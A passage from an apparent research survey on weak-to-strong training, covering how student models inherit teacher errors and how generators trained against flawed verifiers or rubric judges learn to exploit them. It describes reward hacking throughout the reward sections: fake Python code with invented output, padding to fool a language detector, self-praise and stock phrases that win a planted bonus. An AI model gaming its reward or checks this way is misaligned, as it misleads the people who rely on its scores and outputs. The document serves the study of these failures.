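In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added to every question a sentence giving the teacher's verdict and asking for the student's, so the student could copy the teacher by repeating that verdict. The average share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, so human errors could be easier to copy than those of small models.

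### The part of the error that gets through

Theory helps to explain which errors a student copies. A very simple student might only be able to distinguish long answers from short ones. After training, its score for a long answer is the average of the teacher's scores for long answers. If the teacher scores every long answer one point too high, that average is one point too high, and the student copies the error. But if the teacher scores answers with British spelling one point too high and the others one point too low, and half the answers of each length use British spelling, the errors cancel in the average. The student filters out this error because it can't detect spelling.

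The general result has the same form. Let f be the correct label for each question and let the teacher's label be g = f + e, where e is the teacher's error. The student can represent only certain functions, such as weighted sums of a fixed set of internal features. With enough examples, training to minimise squared error finds the one closest to g, called the projection Pg. The remainder is Qg = g − Pg.

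Projecting a sum gives the sum of the projections, so the student ends up with Pf + Pe. Its own error is therefore

(Pf + Pe) − f = Pe − Qf

The two parts are at right angles to each other, like the sides of a right triangle, so their squares add up. Writing ‖·‖² for the average squared size over all questions,

teacher's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖²

The student inherits all of Pe, the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. It filters out Qe, the part it can't represent, but it also misses Qf, the part of the truth it can't represent. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the student's gain over its teacher, ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖².

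This explains why, in an example constructed by Li and Cai, teachers with the same error produce students with different errors. The example has only two directions, one that the student can represent and one that it can't. The part of the truth that the student can't represent has a squared size of 2. The teachers' average squared error is 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, and the two cases differ only in which direction has the larger error.

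| | Teacher error the student can represent | Teacher error it can't represent | Teacher's total error | Truth the student misses | Student's total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Case 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

In the first case, the student does better than its teacher by 2, and in the second it does worse by 1.

The most accurate teacher can therefore be the wrong one to choose. Suppose one teacher has an error of 10.1, of which the student can represent only 0.1, and another has an error of 1.1, of which the student can represent 1. The second teacher is more accurate, but the student would copy ten times as much error from it. Li and Cai prove that the same problem arises when a developer combines several teachers. The weights that make the combined labels most accurate can leave the student with many times more avoidable error than the best weights for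 the student would.

The formulas are less reassuring about blind spots than about biases. Suppose a teacher accepts every proof, including those with a missing step. A student that can represent "accept everything" will fit these labels perfectly, whether or not it has a feature for missing steps. The labels don't distinguish complete proofs from incomplete ones, so the student has nothing to filter out. A real pretrained model may already recognise missing steps and depart from these labels, and the confidence loss would encourage it to, but its ability to do so would have to come from its earlier training.

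### What disagreement between teacher and student reveals

If the student can represent the truth, Qf is zero and the student's gain is ‖Qe‖². This equals ‖g − Pg‖², the average squared disagreement between the teacher's labels and the trained student. Li and Cai note that this relationship comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), who call the disagreement "misfit" in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. If the misfit is 4, the student's error is 4 lower than the teacher's, and the developer can know this without any correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for a measure of error that compares whole probability distributions. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount of their disagreement.

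Misfit can be misleading if the student can't represent the truth. In case 2 of the table, with the errors Li and Cai chose, the average misfit is 5, but the student is worse than its teacher. The student disagrees with the teacher partly because it has filtered out errors and partly because it has failed to learn true things, and you need some correct labels to tell the two apart.

### What the linear model leaves out

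The formulas are exact for squared error, a fixed set of features and plenty of data. Training a whole neural network also changes its features, so the student may become able to represent an error it would otherwise have filtered out. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data, so their experiments don't show how closely a real language model follows it.

The projection also seems to conflict with the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes. A larger model can presumably represent more functions, including more of its teacher's errors, so it should copy more of them.

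A more gradual version of the theory suggests that a student copies a mistake more fully the more strongly its own features represent it. In ridge regression, a common method that penalises large weights, the student learns a fraction s/(s + λ) of any pattern in the labels, where s measures how strongly the student's features represent that pattern and λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ = 1, the student learns 90% of a pattern with s = 9, but only 9% of one with s = 0.1. A large pretrained model may represent the true answer strongly and a small model's quirks only weakly, so it would learn much more of the truth than of the quirks. It would still learn a length bias, because any language model represents length strongly.

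An error in the labels can help this kind of student. In Li and Cai's example, a student learns only half of any label. If the right answer is 1, a correct label leads the student to 0.5, but the teacher's wrong label of 2 leads it to exactly 1. The simple formulas above no longer hold because the teacher's error can partly cancel the student's own.

### When the student's examples differ from the teacher's

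A teacher's bias often comes from a misleading pattern in its training data. In Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures, waterbirds usually appear against water and land birds against land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. Only 5% of the pictures in the original training set show a bird against the opposite background. Accuracy on these minority examples shows whether a classifier relies on the bird or the background.

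Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when the minority share differs between the teacher's training data and the unlabelled examples that the teacher labels for the student. Let t be the share in the teacher's data and u the share in the student's. In a simple case of their theory, the student has plenty of examples, the final test is balanced, and the two models represent the background in unrelated ways. Apart from a common factor, the errors are then

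teacher's error = d + s(0.5 − t)²

student's error = 1 + s(u − t)²

Here d is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the teacher's representation of the background. The number s measures how sharply that representation separates typical from atypical backgrounds.

If t = 0.4, d = 2 and s = 20, the teacher's error is 2.2. If minority examples also make up 40% of the student's data, the student's error is 1, less than half of the teacher's. If they make up only 10%, the student's error is 1 + 20 × 0.3², or 2.8, which is more than the teacher's.

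Labelling more examples with the same 10% share won't fix this. The teacher learned from a limited sample, so its labels contain errors that depend on the background. The student can't represent the teacher's background features, so it learns the average of these errors across its own examples. This average is typically smallest when the examples have the same mix of backgrounds as the teacher's training data. With a different mix, more of the error remains, and adding examples only makes the student learn it more precisely.

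Oddly, the theory implies that having a biased teacher label a balanced set of examples may make the student worse.

Liu, Dong and Lei found this pattern in image classifiers. They used five pretrained vision models, ranging from ResNet-18 (about 12 million parameters) to DINOv2 ViT-L/14 (about 300 million), and trained only the last layer of each. In each pair, the more accurate model was the student. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the student's average gain over the teacher. With a teacher trained on the original, skewed data, the gain was largest when the student's data were similarly skewed, and it shrank as they became more balanced. The teacher stayed the same within each comparison, so a smaller gain meant a less accurate student.

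Their remedy is to train the student a second time, using only the examples on which it is most confident after the first round. The second round also uses a loss that limits the influence of labels the student finds implausible:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the student's probability for the teacher's label. As q approaches zero, this becomes the usual loss, −log p. If the student gives a label a probability of 1%, the usual loss is 4.6, while the new one is 1.8 with q = 0.5.

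The table shows the average relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training when either the teacher's or the student's data were skewed and the other set was balanced. A 7% improvement would raise an accuracy of 80% to about 86%.

| Dataset | Misleading pattern | Minority share in the original data | Improvement in average accuracy | Improvement on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
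| Waterbirds | Bird and background | 5% | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ (faces) | Age and gender | 0.5% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO (cats and dogs) | Animal and indoor or outdoor scene | 5% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | Object and background | 0% | 11.7% | no clear worst group |

The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and setting, and it doesn't require anyone to mark which pictures belong to the minority. When the teacher is biased and the student's data are balanced, it works partly by dropping many of the minority examples, where the teacher's labels are likely to be worst.

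These results show that the student became more accurate, but not how much of the teacher's bias remained. Measuring that would require comparing the student with one trained on correct labels for the same pictures.

### Confident mistakes where the teacher was unsure

A student can also be confidently wrong on questions where its teacher was uncertain. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) calls this blind-spot deception, although its definition does not involve intent to deceive.

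The experiments used Llama models and two collections of paired chatbot answers, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, in which people had marked the better answer. A weak model learned from a third of the human labels and relabelled another third for the strong model. The last third was the test set.

For each test pair, they compared the probability each model assigned to the two answers, averaged over tokens, and converted the difference into a score from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 means the model favours the answer people preferred. A mistake by the strong model counts as blind-spot deception if the strong model scores below 0.25 and the weak model scores between 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows the share of the strong model's mistakes that met this condition. "Examples" means a model trained directly on preferred answers, and "rewards" means it trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

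| Weak model learned from | Strong model learned from | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Examples | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Examples | Rewards | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Rewards | Examples | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Rewards | Rewards | 45.7% | 7.3% |

The rate was highest where the strong model's scores varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight settings. Osooli and colleagues suggest that this variance could serve as an early warning, though they call the evidence exploratory. Part of the correlation follows from how the rate is defined. It counts only mistakes that score below 0.25, which means the model found the tokens of the worse answer about three times as probable, on average, as those of the better one. A model whose scores all stay near 0.5 can therefore make many mistakes that the rate leaves out.

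It isn't clear that these mistakes are inherited. The strong model may have inherited the weak model's slight preference for the worse answer in similar training pairs, then become confident in it during training. It may instead have had the mistaken preference from the start, and the weak model was too unsure to correct it. That also counts as inherited under the definition used here, because a better teacher would have removed the mistake. Or the mistake may come from the reinforcement learning itself and would have appeared even with human labels, in which case it wasn't inherited.

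To help test whether the weak model's labels cause the confident mistakes, one could train the same strong model in the same way on human labels for the same pairs and see whether the mistakes disappear. The table allows only a rough substitute for this test. Among strong models that learned from rewards, changing how the weak model had learned moved the rate from 1.9% to 45.7% on one dataset and from 16.2% to 7.3% on the other. This suggests that the teacher matters, but the two weak models may also be unsure about different questions, which would change the rate even if the strong model's mistakes stayed the same.

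The measure also leaves out cases where both models are confidently wrong, which are the most obvious candidates for copying. A strong student could therefore inherit many of its weak teacher's errors even when the rate of blind-spot deception is low.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all of these experiments, the teacher's labels are for the same task on which the student may go wrong. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it. They gave a language model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers also became fonder of owls, even though the researchers had filtered the data to remove references to the trait.

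The effect generally disappeared unless the teacher and student had the same starting model, or very similar ones. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two networks start with the same parameters, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's outputs, on any subject, also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. The student can therefore pick up other things the teacher has learned.

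A small guide and a large generator have different numbers of parameters, so they can't have started as the same network, and most weak guides probably can't pass on their biases this way. A guide may be able to if it is an earlier version of the generator or another model fine-tuned from the same base. In that case, checking the training data for signs of the guide's bias might find nothing, even though the generator could learn the bias from that data.

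## Which of the guide's errors does a model learn when it is trained on the guide's rewards?

A generator trained on a guide's rewards can learn one of the guide's errors only if its own answers sometimes trigger that error, because a reward only scores an answer the generator wrote, whereas a teacher's label gives the student an answer to imitate. Training can then make the answers that trigger the error more common, so the guide makes the error more often.

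Most of the experiments below use GRPO, the group-relative method from the BiasReducer tests, or a close variant. It turns the guide's score for each answer in a group of answers to the same question into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of four answers get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four get the same reward, the generator learns nothing from that group. As in best-of-N, an error that shifts every score in a group by the same amount has no effect.

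### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are random. A correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. In general,

average reward = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × c

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group average removes the FPR term, because every answer in the group has it. What remains is the true signal multiplied by J = TPR − FPR, the same number that Mukherjee and colleagues use to summarise a verifier in resampling. Here J is 0.7, so the push towards correct answers is 70% as strong as with an exact verifier. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the figure somewhat.) At J = 0 the rewards carry no information, and below zero they favour wrong answers.

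Gupta and Joshi find that experiments broadly agree with this analysis, although false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J. In one experiment they review, Qwen2.5-7B learned competition mathematics with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2. Its accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards flipped on only 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

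When a verifier's error is systematic, J can change during training. Suppose a generator solves 20% of its problems, and a verifier is exact except that it accepts any answer containing the word "python", which appears in 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The false-positive rate starts at 5%, so J starts at 0.95, higher than for the random verifier above. But an answer with the keyword always gets a reward of 1, while other answers get 0.2 on average, so training favours the keyword. If every answer eventually contained it, the false-positive rate would be 100% and J would be zero.

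### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested this by planting errors in an exact verifier. They trained two generators, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In each of 500 training steps, the generator wrote four answers to each of 64 problems. The guide was a program, so its size can't be compared with the generator's, and the planted error was its only weakness.

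The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 new problems after training.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21% | 16% |
| Exact | 86% | 94% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82% | 87% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84% | 80% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula bracket | 85% | 93% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69% | 54% |
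| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 1% | 2% |

In most cases, random errors and systematic false negatives slowed the generator's learning, but it still ended near the accuracy it would have reached with an exact verifier. Egashira and colleagues call this delay. However, OLMo fell well short of that accuracy when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random, perhaps because 500 steps were too few.

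When the verifier accepted near misses, the generator learned to get close to the right answer. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all answers earned the same reward and learning stalled. The "Certainly" error also led to a plateau. The generator learned to open with that word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly.

The "python" error caused collapse. The generator wrote what looked like a Python program rather than simply inserting the keyword into a normal solution. It then made up the program's output, since it had no way to run the code. The verifier rewarded these answers anyway, and the generator lost the arithmetic ability it had started with.

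The researchers had an exact verifier, which serves as the repaired guide in the definition of inherited bias. The "Certainly" error raised Qwen's rate of wrong answers by 21 percentage points, and the "python" error raised it by 85. The results were similar across three random seeds, and OLMo3-32B showed the same three patterns.

A guide that makes fewer errors can still harm training more. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the verifier that accepts near misses, so that it accepted only those above the right number, or only those below it. The new verifier's errors were a subset of the old one's, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because the one-sided errors taught the generator to overestimate or underestimate.

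Accuracy also doesn't measure everything the generator inherits. In another test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo learned to fool the program that identified the language by adding repetitive English words. Egashira and colleagues count both results as delays, since accuracy recovered. But Qwen almost completely inherited the verifier's bias against English.

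### Which triggers the generator picks up

To find out why one trigger keyword causes a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger get under the exact verifier. If half the answers in every group are correct, a trigger that appears only in correct answers has a conditional advantage of +1, and one that appears only in wrong answers has −1.

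They then trained OLMo about 60 times, using a different three-token phrase each time. The verifier accepted any answer that contained the phrase. Each phrase had appeared in 5% to 15% of answers before training. Four examples show the pattern.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the generator learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase at each addition |
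| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To open its solutions with the phrase |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve the problem without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat its instructions instead of answering |

A phrase that tends to appear in good answers spreads even if it is fairly rare, because rewards for correct answers also reinforce it. Once most answers contain it, the verifier accepts nearly everything and learning stalls. If a phrase tends to appear in bad answers, rewards for solving the problem discourage it, so it fades if it is rare but can spread to most answers if it is common.

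Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as an effect of conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency, but final accuracy in the four examples doesn't rise or fall steadily with that product. From the most negative product to the most positive, the accuracies are 2%, 89%, 72% and 68%. It seems better to consider the two factors separately, starting with whether the trigger goes with good answers or bad ones.

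The same error can therefore affect two generators differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect on it. But when the verifier accepted nearly correct answers, this model collapsed at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01%. It could already produce such answers, so rewarding them taught it nothing useful.

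Some triggers are also hard for a model to produce deliberately. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain length range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30% and training was only slower. The rate rose to around 50% for wide ranges, which are easier to hit. Ranges near the length that normal training produces also caused more trouble.

The trigger must also earn rewards often enough for the generator to exploit it. When "python" got a wrong answer rewarded only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the generator didn't exploit the keyword, and accuracy rose almost as it would have with an exact verifier. This is probably because a keyword that works half the time becomes less rewarding than doing the arithmetic once the generator solves more than half of its problems.

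### Mixing in an exact verifier

A developer may be able to use an accurate verifier for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the flawed verifier and an exact one. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the exact verifier in one step out of ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. At that rate, the "python" error still caused collapse, only a little more slowly, and preventing the collapse required using the exact verifier every second step.

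In most cases, the trigger remained. The generator learned to produce it and solve the problem in the same answer. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer in a group, so they all got the same reward and the generator learned nothing from those steps. It kept learning only from the steps with the exact verifier, which didn't penalize a harmless "Certainly". Mixing in an accurate guide can therefore restore accuracy while leaving a stylistic bias in place.

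### Preferences planted in a judge

Medical advice or writing has no exact verifier, so developers often use a language model as judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria to score against. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to see which of a judge's preferences a generator learns to exploit. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. A second judge checks for one planted feature, and the reward is

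reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The rubric score serves as the measure of true quality. The generator was Qwen3-4B and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, so the guide was much larger than the generator. This probably matters little for the planted preference, since a small judge that could spot the feature would give the same bonus. But a small judge would have given less reliable rubric scores, and the experiment doesn't test that.

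The four planted preferences were for particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise, and a rigid format. Wang and colleagues tried each on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. In six of the eight combinations, the generator learned to exploit the preference, and rewards kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The exceptions were warm closings on VerInstruct and the rigid format on HealthBench. Both features are rare in those settings, and the generator may have needed more training to find them.

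The table shows the onset of exploitation, which Wang and colleagues define as the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature have both passed set thresholds. The odds ratio measures whether the feature went with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds of the feature among answers with a rubric score above 0.5, divided by its odds among the rest. The last column gives the trained generator's score on a related benchmark, which is IFBench for VerInstruct and HealthBench's own test for HealthBench.

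| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Warm closings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
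| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Within each dataset, onset came later when the odds ratio was lower. This fits the arithmetic experiments, where triggers that correlated with correct answers spread easily. Self-praise correlated with poor answers and took the longest to spread, but it lowered the benchmark score the most. A short trial of a guide could easily miss it, because the generator would have looked unaffected after 400 steps in both self-praise runs.

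Six runs is a small sample, and the odds ratio can't be the only cause, because the size of the bonus also matters. For particular words on HealthBench, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. How fast exploitation grew after the onset seemed to depend on how easily the generator could produce the feature. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to write in the rigid format, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In training, the format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

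The rubric judge isn't a perfect measure of quality either. Two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any bias the judge had was present both with and without the preference that Wang and colleagues planted, so the comparison isolates the effect of that preference.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

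Researchers chose the triggers in these experiments, and each trigger worked on every question. Real verifiers may have errors that are harder to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested a verifier that developers use, and chose the main predictions and the analysis before collecting the data.

The generator was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and the tasks were 250 short programming problems from MBPP. One set of training runs used the original MBPP tests as the reward, about three per problem, and the other used the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and 400 training steps. The extra tests approximate a repaired guide, so the difference between the two sets of runs directly estimates the error the generator learned from the original tests.

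The generators trained on the original tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward than the other group. But when both groups were graded with the extra tests on new problems, the first group scored only 0.2 points lower. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. Both groups had improved by 2 to 3 points on new MBPP problems, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the small gap.

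The false positives persisted. On problems with leaky tests, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on other problems. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that about half were truly wrong. Most of the rest failed because the extra tests were faulty or the problem allowed more than one convention.

Yet false positives hardly became more common during training. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could explain. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, which usually made up about the same share of the programs that passed the original tests as they did after training. Training on the weak tests therefore didn't introduce these mistakes, but it failed to correct them.

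GRPO's group comparison helps to explain why. If a wrong program and a correct one both pass, they earn the same reward, and training doesn't favour either. Training favours only wrong programs when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass. The errors also had no common trigger. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem doesn't help with the next, whereas "python" worked on every problem.

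Zhang found a possible exception. On new problems whose original tests were leaky, the generators that had trained on the original tests ended 1.6 points behind. But Zhang noticed this gap only after seeing the data, five problems account for 60% of it, and it didn't clearly recur when Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models. The main result also covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn something that works across problems.

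### How the findings fit together

Gupta and Joshi reconcile these results, which look contradictory if one compares only error rates, by asking whether the generator can find and reproduce an error. The generator can't reproduce random errors, so they mostly slow training, though they can lower final accuracy when training time is limited or a KL penalty keeps the generator near its starting point. Errors with a trigger that the generator can learn lead to plateaus or collapse. Errors that depend on the particular question, like those of the leaky tests, either have a limited effect or gradually lower accuracy.

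One of the gradual cases in the survey used answer keys with mistakes that the generator tended to make. Accuracy on mathematics fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by almost 10 points when all of them were. A guide whose errors resemble the generator's could have a similar effect.

The survey also covers a few direct comparisons of weaker and stronger guides. In one, training against a 4-billion-parameter verifier levelled off at a reward of 0.70, while training against a 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 0.87. In another, on medical questions, researchers looked at the rubric criteria that a judge newly marked as satisfied during training. The share marked wrongly grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but showed no such trend with a strong one. Both results suggest that a weak guide's errors do more harm as training goes on.

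But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a generator, 44 use a Qwen model. Few generators have more than 32 billion parameters, most tasks are mathematical, and several important results come from a single run or a single pairing of generator and judge.

The reliance on Qwen is a particular problem. In one experiment, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on completely random rewards, for which J is zero, raised its accuracy on MATH-500 (a set of competition problems) by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models trained on random rewards gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have seen many of the problems before. If so, its progress under a flawed guide is weak evidence of how much harm the guide does.

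### Length and formatting in preference training

A guide can also shape training by judging answers beforehand, rather than scoring them as the generator learns. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the generator learns from pairs of answers to make the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. A reward model often decides which is better.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) used three reward models in this way, with about 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each reward model scored five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and Gemma-2-9B then trained on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. Two of the three guides were smaller than Gemma-2-9B, so this is one of the few training experiments with guides that are weak in that sense.

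The table shows how often, excluding ties, the reward models preferred the longer answer and the answer with more bold text. It also shows how Gemma's answers to a set of test questions changed.

| Reward model | Preferred the longer answer | Change in length | Preferred more bold text | Change in bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55% | +16% | 65% | +43% |
| 7 billion | 63% | +22% | 67% | +26% |
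| 70 billion | 51% | +26% | 67% | +33% |

Answers became longer and more heavily formatted with every guide, but the changes in style didn't closely follow the preferences in the labels. The largest reward model barely favoured longer answers but produced the greatest increase in length. The 70-billion-parameter model preferred the answer with more exclamation marks in 65% of pairs, yet Gemma used slightly fewer after training.

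The table compares Gemma before and after training, so the changes may include effects of DPO unrelated to the guide. A comparison with an edited guide gives a better estimate of the inherited bias. Shinoda and colleagues edited the reward model by finding the neurons whose activity tracked features such as length and bold text and fixing them at their median values. With the edited 2-billion-parameter guide, Gemma's answers were 14% longer than before training, instead of the 16% seen with the unedited guide, and bold text rose by 36% instead of 43%. The number of paragraph breaks returned almost to its original level.

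By that measure, the guide's bias explains only a small part of the extra length. In the edited labels, the longer answer won 52% of the time, close to an even split, but the model's answers still got longer. DPO often lengthens answers, which may account for some of the increase. But counting pairs doesn't measure how much longer the winning answers were, so some of the guide's bias may have remained after the edit. For bold text, the edit hardly changed the labels, so the 7-point difference is probably an underestimate.

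When Shinoda and colleagues instead used a cruder correction, subtracting points for every character, they overcorrected. The 2-billion-parameter guide preferred the longer answer in only 26% of pairs, and Gemma's answers became 10% shorter than before training. Gemma also used more exclamation marks, averaging 0.66 per answer, compared with 0.42 before training and 0.50 under the uncorrected guide.

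The small guide was still useful, though it was less than a quarter of Gemma's size. Even without any correction, training on its labels raised Gemma's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 48% to 59%. Gemma also learned some of the guide's formatting preferences.

### A gap that cancels and a preference that does not

A reward model can treat groups of people differently in two ways, and GRPO passes on only one. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the person was Black or white, or a woman or a man. They selected 1,737 pairs for which this difference shouldn't affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions.

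Demir and colleagues used a reward model with 8 billion parameters and a generator, Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion. Before any training on rewards, the generator wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The reward model scored each answer twice, once under the prompt it was written for and once under the other prompt in the pair. The researchers kept only answers that contained no racial or gendered words to swap, so both scores were for exactly the same text.

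| Answers written for | Average extra score under the white or male prompt |
|---|---|
| White prompts | 0.33 |
| Black prompts | 0.15 |
| Male prompts | 0.38 |
| Female prompts | 0.09 |

All four figures are positive, so the reward model gives the same answer a higher score when the person asking is white or male. For race, this effect is the average of the two figures, (0.33 + 0.15)/2, or about 0.24, and it is almost the same for gender. The effect cancels in GRPO because all the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, even though it looks like the most serious bias in the table.

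An answer also gains more from the white prompt if the generator wrote it for a white person. Half the difference, (0.33 − 0.15)/2, or about 0.09, is the bonus an answer gets for being scored under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the bonus is about 0.15. This suggests that the reward model prefers answers tailored to the person's race or gender. Answers in the same group can differ in how tailored they are, so this preference doesn't cancel out within the group, and the model can learn it.

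Training did appear to amplify the bias. At first, answers written for the two groups scored about equally when the researchers swapped words such as "she" and "he" and scored both under the same prompt. After 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, the generator's answers for each group scored higher under that group's prompt than its answers for the other group did. Judge models also found more stereotypes, changes of tone and unrequested remarks about race or gender. The bias grew while general quality improved, as measured by answers to new prompts that mentioned no person.

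The comparison is between the generator before and after training, not between two versions of the guide, so it doesn't prove that the reward model's preference caused all of these changes. But the growing gap in scores under the same prompt suggests that the preference contributed.

Demir and colleagues then kept the reward model unchanged and modified the generator's training objective. Their most successful method takes the answers to both prompts, swaps the demographic words so that every answer refers to the same person, and scores them all under one prompt. The generator loses reward if the two sets of answers have different average scores. Because both sets are scored under the same prompt, the harmless constant gap cancels out and only differences between the answers affect the penalty.

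The judge models rated the generator's answers as more even-handed after training with this method than after ordinary GRPO, and general quality was about the same. But on a test of bias in yes-or-no decisions about people of different races and genders, every method, including this one, left the generator with a larger gap between groups than it had before training on rewards.

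## Does a stronger generator resist the guide's errors or find more of them?

If a developer keeps a small guide but replaces the generator with a much better one, the guide's errors may matter less. The new generator makes fewer mistakes for the guide to miss, and its behavior may be harder to shift. For example, if a reward model's bias multiplies the odds of an invented reference by eight, a generator that invents references in 10% of its answers will do so in 47%, while one that starts at 1% will reach only 7.5%.

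But the mistakes a stronger generator still makes may be harder for a weak guide to detect. A stronger generator may also be better at producing outputs that the guide wrongly rates highly.

For a verifier that accepts or rejects answers, both arguments fit into a rearranged version of the formula for accepted accuracy:

odds that an accepted answer is wrong = (1 − p)/p × FPR/TPR

As the generator's accuracy p rises, the first factor falls. If the generator's mistakes also become harder to spot, the false-positive rate rises, and so does the second factor. The net effect depends on which factor changes more.

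### Fewer mistakes, but harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that introduced weak-to-strong search, measured the second factor in *Variation in Verification*. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and each model served as both generator and verifier. They drew 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in verbal reasoning from 12 benchmarks. The verifier wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict, without seeing the right answer.

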